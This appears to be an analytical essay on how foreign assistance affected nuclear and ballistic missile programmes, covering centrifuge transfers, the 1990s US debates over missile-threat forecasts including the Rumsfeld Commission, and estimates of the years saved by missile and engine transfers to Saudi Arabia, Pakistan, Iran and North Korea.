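
According to the Wilson Center profile *Alexander H. Montgomery*, Montgomery also points out that every other country has taken longer to get the bomb than the Manhattan Project did, and he attributes this to the difficulty of moving nuclear ideas and equipment. This is weak evidence that help does harm, because the Manhattan Project had the world's largest economy and many of the world's best physicists behind it. A country with a tenth of those resources could gain a great deal from foreign help and still be slower.

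Hymans thinks foreign help can greatly speed up a well-run project but may leave a badly run one worse off. In his account, political leaders in many developing countries interfere in technical decisions, promote flatterers and drive away good scientists. China avoided this under General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the bomb project and let the experts decide. The project finished three years ahead of schedule, two years before the Cultural Revolution sent many scientists to work on farms. Iraq spent about a billion dollars, became dependent on unreliable foreign suppliers, and produced no highly enriched uranium.

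Foreign help clearly did damage in Argentina, although the project there was not a bomb. In 1948 President Juan Perón gave Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, a secret island laboratory to produce controlled nuclear fusion. In early 1951 Richter told Perón that he had succeeded, and Perón announced it to the world, but Richter had misread his own experiment. By then Perón had lost the support of Argentina's own physicists. A government without good scientists of its own has trouble judging whether a foreign expert is useful.

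Hymans's argument is hard to use in a forecast because good management is easier to recognise after a project has succeeded. Few outsiders could have judged Nie's management in 1960. But some signs of bad management are visible early. The CIA had noted Libya's poor leadership and lack of planning twelve years before Khan's large deliveries began.

### Reactors, training and other civil help

Most nuclear trade is civil, and whether it leads to weapons is a separate dispute, with results on every side.

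Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that civil programmes train physicists and engineers, so a weapons programme has a lower expected cost and is more tempting when a threat appears. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link for IAEA technical aid related to the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing. Both results appear in the literature review in Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017).

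Kroenig, by contrast, found a negative coefficient for foreign help with building a research or power reactor in every model, and it was statistically significant in some. Bleek also found a negative link between civil help and getting the bomb in some of his models, but he did not believe the help could have caused this link and suspected a missing variable.

Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes, meaning those running or building power reactors, were not significantly more likely than others to start seeking nuclear weapons. Among countries with a weapons programme, those that also had an energy programme were not significantly more likely to acquire a weapon. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but thinks politics cancels this out. Regular foreign purchases, known sites and inspectors make a secret weapons programme easier to detect.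 A country with an energy programme also has more to lose from sanctions, which can cut off its fuel and equipment.

The lack of a significant link doesn't rule one out, particularly with about ten acquisitions to study. But the result is hard to reconcile with the old warning that every power reactor is a step towards a bomb. It also suggests why civil and sensitive help might have opposite effects, since a reactor bought openly brings scrutiny that smuggled centrifuges avoid.

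After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and the offer of help persuaded some countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Gibbons 2019, *Supply to Deny*). Studies of recipients can easily miss this effect. Kroenig found that members of the treaty were less likely to acquire the bomb, though some of that may be because countries that don't want one are more willing to sign.

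Civil help can also weaken a weapons programme by giving its scientists other places to work. Hymans tests this idea on Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito. The United States, the Soviet Union and European countries gave it three research reactors, reprocessing technology and training in leading laboratories. In 1964 an official American estimate listed it among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to. Yugoslavia worked on weapons for at least 15 years in total without building one.

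Many of the scientists who had trained abroad stayed there or went back to the West for better careers. Others used their foreign reputations to oppose the bomb at home. A physicist who worked on a secret weapon could not publish, and colleagues abroad would have disapproved. Hymans expects this effect to matter most in developing countries with badly managed programmes, and least in very large countries such as China and India, which can lose some of their scientists without much harm. One country's experience doesn't show how common the effect is, and Khan is a counterexample, since he also trained in the West but went home.

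Hymans lists reprocessing among the help Yugoslavia received, but Yugoslavia is not one of Kroenig's twelve recipients. Adding it would lower the base rate to four in thirteen.

### Centrifuges with and without help

All of these comparisons depend on foreign help being scarce and valuable. For centrifuges, that may have stopped being true decades ago. In a study of 21 centrifuge programmes, Kemp and colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. More than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries did so with minimal technical and human resources.

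*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. The design stayed the same while ordinary machine tools improved, so the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Kemp told MIT News that the remaining difficulty is running a research programme, which seems to have defeated Libya and possibly Iraq. He agrees with Hymans on that point.

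Kemp's findings do not refute Kroenig's, because a country can build centrifuges without going on to build a bomb. Most of the countries Kemp studied, including Italy and Sweden, stopped before building weapons. But if Kemp is right, a transfer of centrifuge technology today should affect when a country gets a bomb more than whether it gets one. A country's lack of a foreign supplier would also be less reassuring.

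Some of Kemp's best evidence that centrifuges are easy to build comes from a case that began with a technology transfer. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist whom the Soviets held after World War II, helped them develop a simple, reliable centrifuge. The US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to the University of Virginia in 1958 to reproduce it. A team of at most 15 people at Union Carbide, a commission contractor, then used the Soviet design to build a working cascade (a set of connected centrifuges) within 15 months. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes this history using Kemp's research and declassified documents.

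In February 1960, Union Carbide also estimated how long other countries would take to produce highly enriched uranium, or a weapon, using centrifuges. Its engineers divided the countries into three classes by industry and education and gave an estimate for each class. In 1964 they revised the estimates, with separate figures for countries with and without outside knowledge.

| Class of country | Examples | 1960 forecast | 1964, without US know-how | 1964, with US know-how |
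|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y, limited industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Z, little industry | Egypt, Pakistan | 8 years, with help from a class X country | Could not do it | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

By the 1964 figures, help would save an industrial country three years and a moderately industrialized one two years, while the weakest countries could build the plant only with help. Neither Kroenig nor his critics directly measured how the effect of help varies with a country's industrial ability. This variation fits Kemp's claim only if better tools later moved the weakest countries into a higher class, as he argues. In 1960, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission already thought that 20 to 30 countries besides the United States and West Germany had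 the skills to develop centrifuges.

Pakistan offers a rough test of the nine-year estimate in a 1964 engineering study. Khan had copied the Urenco designs by 1975, and his agents bought equipment abroad. Adding nine years to 1975 gives a forecast that Pakistan would have enough uranium for a weapon in 1984. If Pakistan had its first weapon in about 1987, the forecast was at most three years too early, or at most six if Kroenig's date of 1990 is right. The American analysts who ignored Pakistan's centrifuges in April 1978 could therefore have used the study to get a usable timetable.

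The timetable would have been a poor guide for the Khan network's other customers. Libya had enriched no uranium after six years, and Iran took about 26 years to get within a few months of having enough material for a bomb, though it did not work at full speed throughout. Union Carbide's engineers classed countries by industry and education, and might well have put Libya in the same class as Pakistan.

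## Who was right about foreign help in the US missile forecasts of the 1990s?

Union Carbide's engineers gave one timetable for countries with outside knowledge and another for countries without it. In the 1990s, American missile forecasters argued publicly over whether the timetable for countries without outside knowledge applied to any real country. In November 1995, intelligence analysts wrote that no new country would be able to hit the American mainland with a ballistic missile for fifteen years. In July 1998, a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, replied that North Korea and Iran could do so within about five years of deciding to, because they could get so much help from abroad. North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017. Neither Iran nor Iraq had tested one by December 2026.

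### What the 1995 analysts assumed about help

The first forecast, the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), was a national estimate covering 18 countries but not Russia, China, France or Britain. It concluded that none of the 18 would "develop or otherwise acquire" a missile that could threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada. This conclusion covered missiles a country bought as well as those it developed itself, but it left out threats to Alaska and Hawaii. The analysts thought the Taepo Dong 2, which North Korea was developing, could reach parts of Alaska and the westernmost Hawaiian islands and might enter service between 2000 and 2005 at the earliest.

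The analysts called foreign assistance "a wild card" that could help a country solve hard problems quickly, making its progress difficult to predict. They estimated, for example, that a country might need ten years or more to develop its own guidance system for a long-range missile but could probably buy one within five. Buying one would not necessarily mean having the missile sooner, because most of the analysts thought propulsion was the harder problem. The countries that worried US officials had built their missiles around the Scud, a short-range Soviet design, and an ICBM needs much better engines and lighter structures.

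They expected North Korea to have no missile with a longer range than the Taepo Dong 2 before 2010. If its programme was more aggressive than they believed, it might have one "as early as 2010", and substantial foreign help would make that more likely. They thought Iran would need more than 15 years, and Iraq at least 15 even with substantial help and no sanctions. They cited Libya as an example of help that had achieved little. A German company had started work on a short-range missile there in the 1970s, but Libya still had only unguided rockets that flew about 200 km.

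The analysts also expected that no country with ICBMs would sell one. Every owner had agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control agreement among supplier countries, and each would worry that the buyer might aim the missile back at it. The analysts didn't think a country would save much time by buying a space launcher, a rocket that puts satellites into orbit, because it would still have to fit new guidance and a re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead from heat as it falls through the atmosphere.

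In the body of the estimate, the analysts treated foreign help as uncertain, but they attached no probability to their main conclusion. Congress's auditors criticised this in the GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), finding that the analysts had worded the conclusion with 100 percent certainty, which their own caveats and gaps in evidence did not support.

### The Gates panel

Some members of Congress suspected that the analysts had played down the threat for political reasons. Congress ordered an outside review, and the CIA's director asked Robert Gates, a former director, to lead it. In the CIA's *Independent Panel Review of "Emerging Missile Threats to North America"* (1996), Gates and his colleagues reported no sign of political pressure, but they called the estimate "politically naive" and thought it foolish to have paid so little attention to Alaska and Hawaii. According to the Arms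 Control Association, Representative Curt Weldon still wasn't convinced that the panel had refuted the charge of political influence.

The panel thought the analysts had a stronger case than they had made. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher, both with far greater resources than North Korea. A country that secretly bought foreign parts would still have to make them work together, which would be slow even with foreign engineers. It would also have to test the missile in flight, where others could see it. The panel therefore thought a developing country was unlikely to develop an ICBM before 2010, even with foreign hardware and technical help.

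The panel was less confident about sales. Ten years earlier, hardly anyone would have believed the Soviet Union was about to disappear, so Russia or China might also change policy within fifteen years and sell a long-range missile. The panel worried that Russia's struggling weapons institutes would leak equipment and expertise. It also recommended a permanent "red team" to look for routes to a missile that analysts had missed. In 1963, when American analysts were estimating when China's plutonium reactor would be ready, such a team might have asked whether China could build a bomb from uranium instead.

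### "Not a wild card"

The law that ordered the Gates review also created the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, known as the Rumsfeld Commission. The Republican majority in Congress chose six of its nine members, but the commission also included a former Carter administration official and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised many federal commissions. All nine agreed on the conclusions in its *Executive Summary*, which states, "Foreign assistance is not a wild card. It is a fact."

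The commissioners argued that any country with a well-developed Scud-based industry could use the foreign help then available to fly a missile of up to ICBM range within about five years of deciding to. They applied this estimate to North Korea and Iran, and gave Iraq ten years because of the damage from war and inspections. The United States might not learn of the decision for several of those years. It might have little or no warning if a country bought complete missiles, launched shorter-range ones from ships or tested in someone else's territory.

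Their best evidence came from medium-range missiles. China had sold complete missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988. In April 1998 Pakistan flew the Ghauri, its version of North Korea's 1,300-km No Dong. Nobody could have predicted that flight from Pakistan's own earlier work. North Korea had deployed the No Dong after what seemed to be a single successful test, although American analysts had expected a series.

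Analysts usually projected forward from what they knew a country had achieved, whereas the commissioners asked what it still had to do and whether it could get the missing pieces at home or abroad. They gave weight to "inputs", such as the foreign technology a country was seeking and how urgently it was building. This reduces the risk of missing progress that a recipient hides. But inputs are better evidence of effort than of success, as the exaggerated 1982 forecast for Pakistan had shown.

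The commissioners also used their five-year figure for two different achievements. In one passage they meant the time to a first flight, and in another the time until a country could "inflict major destruction on the U.S.," which also requires a working re-entry vehicle and a warhead small enough for the missile to carry.

### The replies and the launch of August 1998

CIA director George Tenet defended his agency's longer timetable on the day the report came out, according to Cerniello's *Rumsfeld Panel Releases Report on Missile Threat to U.S.* The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, responded on 24 August in a letter from their chairman, General Hugh Shelton. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Missile Controversies* (1999) reproduces parts of it. Shelton wrote that the chiefs remained confident of getting warning of any "indigenous" ICBM programme, and that they thought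 it unlikely that a country could build one quickly and unnoticed with foreign help.

Rumsfeld told the Senate that it made no sense to promise warning of indigenous missile programmes, because no country of concern had one. He was right that such a promise is of little use if every programme has foreign help, but it did not follow that this help would produce an ICBM in five years.

The CIA's missile specialist, Robert Walpole, gave a more precise reply in September. He said the agency could give five years' warning before a hostile country deployed an ICBM, unless the country bought an ICBM, a space launcher or a complete factory, or already had its own launcher. Converting a launcher might take only two years. Walpole thought Russia and China were unlikely to sell ICBMs, launchers or factories under their current policies, but he was less sure about the distant future.

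He also pointed out that Iran had taken a long time even with help. Its Shahab 3, a version of the No Dong, first flew in July 1998, five years after North Korea's test. To reach the United States from Iran, a missile would have to fly about 10,000 km, nearly eight times the Shahab 3's range.

On 31 August, a week after Shelton's letter, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong 1. American intelligence had expected the launch of a two-stage medium-range missile, but the rocket had a third stage and carried a small satellite. The third stage failed, and the satellite did not reach orbit.

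The launch made the Commission look prescient, although its members had not foreseen it either. Rumsfeld told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that October that "none of us anticipated this type of flight" (*Missile Threats to the United States*, 1998). He argued that North Korea had shown it could separate rocket stages, which many experts had thought too hard for it in the near term. The sceptics had been wrong about that, but North Korea had not tested a re-entry vehicle, and intelligence analysts later calculated that one would take up about two-thirds of the rocket's small payload. The remaining capacity was probably too small for an early nuclear weapon.

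At the same hearing Rumsfeld cut Iraq's ten years to five, because UN inspections there now seemed likely to end.

### From "likely" to "could"

The next full estimate, whose public version is the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), adopted much of the Commission's approach. The analysts counted a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, which by their own account made the projected dates a few years earlier. They considered threats to all fifty states and looked ahead to 2015. They also emphasized what countries "could" do, often before explaining what was likely.

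The forecast for Iraq shows how emphasizing what a country "could" do can mislead. Most of the analysts believed that Iraq "could" test an ICBM with a light payload within a few years if it began at once. They thought this much less likely than a later test of a larger missile, and they disagreed about whether Iraq would test any ICBM by 2015. A hurried reader would remember "a few years" and miss these doubts. Some of the analysts objected that the emphasis on "could" gave implausible missiles too much credence, and the council printed their objection.

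A forecast that something "could" happen is almost impossible to refute, because it remains true even if the event never happens. "Could" gives roughly the earliest possible date, while "likely" gives something closer to the most probable date. Much of the quarrel between 1995 and 1999 came from comparing the two. A planner deciding whether to build missile defences might want both dates, since construction takes years and a late warning would be useless. But the planner would also need to know how improbable the early date was.

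The 1999 analysts improved on both earlier groups in one way, by giving different dates for different kinds of help. They thought Iraq could launch a Taepo Dong 2 within months of buying a complete one from North Korea. If it bought only the engines, it could test an ICBM by about 2005, and if it worked alone, it would probably need until about 2010. By these estimates, buying the engines would save Iraq about five years. The analysts gave no figure for the chance that North Korea would sell Iraq either the engines or a complete missile.

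The Commission's defenders thought the new estimate was still too mild. In *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spencer (1999) argued that North Korea's tests of the No Dong were in effect tests of Iran's and Pakistan's missiles too. A recipient can skip tests that its supplier has already done. This explains the Ghauri well, but the argument applies only when the supplier has a finished missile to copy. The analysts thought Russia and China were unlikely to sell their ICBMs, and North Korea, which was willing to sell missiles, had not yet flown an ICBM.

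### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | What happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1995: no new missile able to reach the 48 states by late 2010 | North Korea's first ICBM test, July 2017 | Correct |
| 1995: no ICBM in Iran or Iraq within 15 years | No test by either | Correct |
| 1995: no country sells an ICBM | No sale has come to light | Apparently correct |
| 1996, Gates panel: ICBM unlikely before 2010, even with foreign help | First test in 2017 | Correct |
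| 1998, Commission: North Korea about five years from a decision | First test 19 years after the report | Depends on the decision date |
| 1998, Commission: Iran about five years from a decision | No test after 28 years | Depends on the decision date |
| 1998, Commission: Iraq ten years from a decision, later cut to five | No test; the US invaded in 2003 | Depends on the decision date |
| 1999: Taepo Dong 2 test probably that year, unless politics delayed it | First flight in July 2006, a failure | Seven years too early, but hedged |
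| 1999: North Korean ICBM threat most likely by 2015 | Satellite in orbit in 2012, ICBM test in 2017 | About two years too early for a missile |
| 1999: Iranian ICBM threat "probably" by 2015 | No ICBM test | Wrong |
| 1999: Iraqi ICBM threat "possibly" by 2015 | No ICBM test | Too vague to score |

The 1995 analysts have the best record, since their main forecast held for more than six years beyond the period it covered. Leaving out Alaska and Hawaii made little difference, because the Taepo Dong 2 did not fly until 2006 and then failed within a minute. Someone who always said "no" would have done as well, but the analysts deserve more credit because their reason, the difficulty of moving beyond Scud propulsion, also held up. North Korea's 2017 missile used a new engine, whose origin experts still dispute, rather than the enlarged Scud technology that the Commission had expected. The auditors'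 criticism also still stands, because the fact that nobody sold an ICBM doesn't prove that the chance of a sale was zero.

The 1999 analysts split into three groups over Iran. One thought a test of an ICBM that could threaten the United States was very likely before 2015, another gave it a better than even chance, and the third gave it a less than even chance. If those phrases mean 90, 60 and 40 percent, the groups' Brier scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16. Only the most sceptical group did better than a constant 50 percent guess, which would score 0.25.

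The State Department's intelligence bureau made an even better forecast. In February 2001 Thomas Fingar, a senior official there, testified that only North Korea could threaten American territory with new missiles in that decade, and only if it abandoned its moratorium on long-range tests. He named the country, the period and a condition that outsiders could observe.

In the summer of 2003, five years after the Commission's report, Thielmann wrote in *Rumsfeld Reprise* that the Commission had been "spectacularly wrong". None of the countries it worried about had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. Thielmann had run an office in the same State Department bureau, so he was also defending his former colleagues' judgement. He said the Commission might have misjudged what these countries intended, how fast they could work, or both. He criticised it most for blurring the difference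 between what was likely and what was merely possible. Its report had helped to justify US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

North Korea's moratorium on missile tests, declared in September 1999, weakens part of this criticism, because a country that has promised not to test may be more capable than it looks. But the failed test in 2006 suggests that North Korea was not simply holding back a finished missile.

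Both sides were partly right about foreign help. The Commission was right that help was widespread, and Walpole agreed that it was fundamental to the spread of shorter-range missiles. The 1995 analysts had also recorded North Korean, Russian and Chinese help to Iran, but they may have been wrong to treat something so common mainly as a caveat. The Commission erred in the other direction by inferring a fixed timetable from the presence of help. Iran had three suppliers in the 1990s and still had no ICBM three decades later. Foreign help was a "wild card" more in its amount and effect than in whether it existed.

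### Five years from a decision that nobody can see

The five-year rule fits every outcome unless somebody knows when a country decided to acquire an ICBM, and the commissioners had warned that the United States might not know this for years. If a country first tests an ICBM in 2017, someone who believes the rule can say that it decided in 2012. If the first test had come in 2006, they could have said 2001, and if the country never tests one, they can say it never decided to acquire one.

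The Commission did hint that both countries might already have decided. It wrote that North Korea and Iran both placed a high priority on threatening American territory and were "even now" pursuing the means to do it. In September 1998 Rumsfeld said that North Korea's decision "could have been made four years ago". If so, the five-year rule predicted a North Korean ICBM in 1999. If both countries had decided by July 1998, both should have had one by July 2003. Thielmann tested this version of the forecast, and it failed because neither country had one by then. But the Commission had not committed itself to this version, since it wrote that Iran might already have decided or might do so later.

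To turn the rule into a forecast, the commissioners would have needed to estimate the yearly chance that a country would decide to acquire an ICBM. To have one by July 2013, fifteen years after the report, a country had to make that decision by July 2008. If the chance of a decision was 3 percent a year, the chance of an ICBM by July 2013 was 26 percent. At 10 percent a year it was 65 percent, and at 20 percent a year it was 89 percent. All three cases use the Commission's five years, so a reader could accept that figure and still not know whether an ICBM was likely by 2013.

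American forecasts about Iran still take this form. The US threat assessment of March 2026 stated that Iran's space launchers could lead to a usable ICBM by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so", according to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*. In *Tehran Reloads*, Kasapoglu compares the layout of Iran's three-stage Qased launcher, which put a military satellite into orbit in April 2020, to that of an ICBM.

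Iran still lacked a re-entry vehicle. The 1995 analysts had expected a country that could solve the other problems to have little trouble making a simple one, and Rumsfeld told the Senate in 1998 that the technology was on the open market. But in February 2026 David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, told Reuters that Iran still needed "lots of work" on one (Landay, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026, *Trump Iranian missile claim unsupported by U.S. intelligence, say sources*). An anonymous source in the same article thought Iran would probably take up to eight years to have a working ICBM, even with Chinese or North Korean help. That would be about 2034, only a year before the date in the official assessment, so this source apparently expected help to save little time.

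Iran's foreign minister said that same month that his country deliberately kept the range of its missiles below 2,000 km. If that was true, Iran had never made the decision from which the Commission's forecast counts. In early November 2026 the Revolutionary Guards, who control Iran's main missile force, announced that they had lifted the limit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Unveil Underground 'Missile City'* (2026). Days later Tasnim, a news agency with links to the Guards, suggested that Iran could develop a missile able to reach the United States. Israel National News's *IRGC-linked outlet says Iran could develop missiles that reach US* (2026) connects Tasnim's suggestion to a directive attributed to the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei.

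If the announcement counts as the decision, then under the Commission's rule a first flight would come by about November 2031. But lifting a range limit is not an order to build an ICBM, so if 2031 passes without a test, a defender of the rule could still say that Iran had not yet decided.

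## How large were the jumps when missiles or engines changed hands?

In 1988 the United States discovered that Saudi Arabia, which had no ballistic missiles of its own, had bought Chinese ones with a range of 3,100 km. Ten years later Pakistan and Iran each flew a 1,300-km missile based on North Korea's No Dong. In July 2017 North Korea flew its first ICBM, perhaps with an engine from abroad. The gains in range are much easier to state than the number of years each transfer saved, which depends on how fast the country would have progressed without it.

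### Finished missiles

The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998) lists two Chinese sales of complete missile systems: the CSS-2 to Saudi Arabia and the 350-km-range M-11 to Pakistan.

Saudi Arabia had hardly any rocketry of its own, so studying it would not have warned American officials of the missile purchase. China had already tested the missile, so Saudi Arabia did not need to flight-test it and had to wait only for delivery and training.

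Saudi Arabia had no earlier missiles, so its jump can't be calculated in years from a trend. North Korea offers a rough comparison. It was building copies of the 300-km Soviet Scud by the mid-1980s but did not successfully fly a missile in the 3,000-km class until 2016. In one deal, Saudi Arabia bought missiles with a range that North Korea took about three decades to reach, though it did not gain North Korea's ability to build more.

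The Chinese M-11's real advantage for Pakistan was that China had already made it work, so range is a poor measure of what Pakistan gained. In 1989 Pakistan had announced two rockets of its own and claimed the larger could reach about 300 km. By that claim, the M-11 added only 50 km.

### The No Dong and its copies

The Commission reported that North Korea supplied technology, technicians and mobile launchers, as well as finished missiles, to countries including Iran and Pakistan. Pakistan's Ghauri and Iran's Shahab 3 were versions of the No Dong, and both had a range of about 1,300 km. Pakistan's longest-range missile had previously been the M-11, at 350 km, and Iran's had been a Scud bought from North Korea, at 500 km.

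The time from transfer to first flight is uncertain because the deals were secret, and sources disagree about when the No Dong first flew. The Commission knew of a single test, in 1993, while the *Missile Issue Brief* puts the first test in 1990. If North Korea handed over the technology only after a No Dong had flown, its customers took at most five years to reach their own first flights, counting from 1993, or eight, counting from 1990.

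Forecasters did best when they already knew about the transfer. The Commission wrote on 15 July 1998 that Iran might test the Shahab 3 "at any time", and Iran tested it later that month. This was a short-term forecast about a missile near completion, so it only weakly supports the Commission's predictions about ICBMs. American agencies had done worse with the supplier, North Korea. The Commission judged that North Korea had deployed the No Dong long before the US government realised. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *NoDong* gives 1994 as the year the No Dong entered service.

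### Where did the 2017 engine come from?

North Korea tested the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, eight times in 2016, and seven of the tests failed, according to NBC News' *North Korea's new missile technology may have Soviet roots*. In 2017 it flew two new missiles with a different engine, the intermediate-range Hwasong-12 and the Hwasong-14 ICBM. In *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success*, Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, wrote that no other country had moved from medium-range missiles to an ICBM so quickly. He thought this was too fast for North Korea to have done alone and concluded that the engine came from a foreign source.

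In photographs, Elleman saw that the North Korean engine looked like the RD-250, a Soviet design from the 1960s that powered one of the Soviet Union's ICBMs. But the RD-250 has two combustion chambers and the North Korean engine has one, and he did not believe that North Korean engineers could have made that change. The Daily Signal's *Ukraine Says Its Rocket Engines Not Behind North Korea's Missile Success* quotes his inference that the modified engines came from Energomash in Russia or Yuzhnoye in Ukraine, because those firms had the expertise. He suggested that criminals had bought them from badly paid workers. SpaceWar's *NKorean missiles based on motor from ex-Soviet plant* quotes his argument that smugglers could have moved the engines by train through Russia, because they were less than two metres tall and one metre wide. He did not accuse the Ukrainian government, and the Ukrainian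 manufacturer denied any involvement.

US intelligence agreed with Elleman about the engine's design but apparently not about where it was built. The Diplomat's *North Korea's New High-Performance Missile Engines Likely Weren't Made in Russia* (2017) reported that in August 2017 US officials described the engine as a single-chamber variant of the RD-250 family with 48 tons of thrust, and doubted that it was built in Russia or Ukraine.

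Other specialists thought that North Korea could have built the engine itself. Joshua Pollack, the editor of the *Nonproliferation Review*, argued in *How North Korea makes its missiles* that Elleman and a companion article in the New York Times had made crucial mistakes. The Atlantic Council's *North Korean Missile Engines* criticized the evidence for a Ukrainian origin. Elleman had relied on unnamed Western visitors who said that a single-chamber version was on display at a university near Yuzhnoye, and that a local engineer had boasted of making it. His account also depended on there being a secret store of old engines that someone could modify. But RussianSpaceWeb's *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm* questioned whether know-how alone could explain the engine, given the work needed to reproduce and redesign one.

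Elleman argues convincingly about which design the engine came from, but his case for where it was built is weak. North Korea might have obtained drawings, a few sample engines or help from a former Soviet engineer, and then done much of the work at home. Where the engines are built matters to a forecaster because a country that relies on smuggled engines can build only as many missiles as it has engines, a limit that goes away if it can make its own.

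North Korea's later tests are better explained by a capable domestic industry than by a small stock of imported engines. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the first report of the eleven-country Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), lists flights of the larger Hwasong-17 in 2022, a solid-fuel ICBM three times in 2023 and another solid-fuel model in 2024. Liquid-fuel engines are of little help in building solid-fuel missiles. However, the later tests do not establish who made the engines that flew in 2017.

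### The sceptics before 2017

Markus Schiller, a German rocket engineer, had doubted North Korea's abilities for years. In *The DPRK Missile Show* (2010), he and Robert Schmucker called its missile programme "a comedy". Schiller developed the argument in RAND's *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat* (2012). The usual account was that North Korea got Scuds from Egypt, worked out how to copy them and built perhaps 1,000 missiles of various types. Schiller compared five hypotheses about the programme with the evidence and preferred the one he called "Bluff", that its main purpose was to look threatening.

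The United States flew its Atlas ICBM 125 times before putting it into service, and the Soviet Union flew the R-16 90 times. Brookings' *North Korea and Nuclear-Armed Missiles* used these figures to ask how North Korean engineers could learn enough from a handful of flights, or none. The Asan Institute (2014), a think tank in Seoul, similarly doubted that a mock-up of a new ICBM showed significant progress.

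A country's own test count is poor evidence of what it can fly if someone else has done the testing, as with the Ghauri. If North Korea depended on foreign missiles, as Schiller suspected, one good engine from abroad could make years of failed or missing tests irrelevant. Elleman accepted that dependence and used it to explain the jump. In *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?*, Elleman and Werk (2016) had also rejected the idea that North Korea copied its Scuds, and thought it had bought them or built them under licence. The sceptics may therefore have judged North Korea's engineers correctly and still underestimated its missiles. The few flights of 2017 could not establish whether those missiles were reliable.

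Official forecasts of when North Korea would have an ICBM varied widely. In January 2011 Robert Gates, by then secretary of defence, predicted that it would have one by 2016, in small numbers and with limited capability. The first flight, of the Hwasong-14, came in July 2017, about 18 months after the start of 2016. Later forecasters were less accurate. According to Good Authority, President Trump's advisers reportedly told him that he had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. The Hwasong-14 flew less than six months into his term. A first flight does not prove that a missile can deliver a warhead, so the advice was not plainly wrong, but it implied that a flight so soon was very unlikely.

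### How many years did each transfer save?

North Korea has the longest test record of these countries, but even there the estimated size of the jump depends on the trend assumed. If its missiles had a range of 300 km in 1985, the increase to 1,300 km with the No Dong in 1993 was a gain of 125 km a year. At that pace, it would have reached 5,500 km, the minimum range for an ICBM, in about 2027, ten years after its actual ICBM flight in 2017. If range instead grew by a fixed percentage, about 20 percent a year, it would have reached 5,500 km in 2001, 16 years before that flight.

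The next two rows measure the trend up to 2016 instead. The last counts the Musudan's one success as a range of 3,000 km.

| Earlier progress | ICBM's arrival if range grew by a fixed distance each year | ICBM's arrival if range grew by a fixed percentage each year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km in 1985 to 1,300 km in 1993 | 10 years early | 16 years late |
| 300 km in 1985 to 1,300 km in 2016 | 129 years early | 29 years early |
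| 300 km in 1985 to 3,000 km in 2016 | 28 years early | 7 years early |

The 129-year figure is large mostly because North Korea gained so little range after 1993, and nobody seriously expected the country to take until 2146 to build an ICBM. North Korea had also put a satellite into orbit with its Unha-3 rocket in December 2012, and a forecaster who treated that launch as evidence of long-range rocketry would have seen a smaller jump in 2017. AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years, so whether the 2017 flight qualifies can depend on which earlier rockets are included. The most defensible conclusion is that progress sped up sharply after 2016. The record doesn't support a single number of years for the jump, or show how much of the gain came from foreign help and how much from North Korean work.

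Pakistan and Iran had reached their earlier missile ranges mostly through purchases, so their past progress is little guide to what they could have done alone. North Korea's early pace can serve as a crude substitute.

| Recipient and transfer | Range before | Range after | Gain in years at 125 km a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, complete CSS-2s | None | 3,100 km | 25 |
| Pakistan, complete M-11s | About 300 km, by its own claim | 350 km | Less than 1 |
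| Pakistan, No Dong technology | 350 km | 1,300 km | 8 |
| Iran, No Dong technology | 500 km | 1,300 km | 6 |
| North Korea, possible foreign engine | 1,300 km | At least 5,500 km | 34 |

These figures do not subtract the time that passed between one missile and the next. Pakistan and Iran had acquired their earlier missiles in the early 1990s, six or seven years before they flew the No Dong copies, so neither beat North Korea's pace by more than about two years. Both may still have saved much more time than that, because nothing suggests that either could have matched North Korea's pace alone. That pace is also a questionable standard, because it too was partly the result of help if Elleman and Werk were right about the Scuds.

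### Russian help to North Korea since 2023

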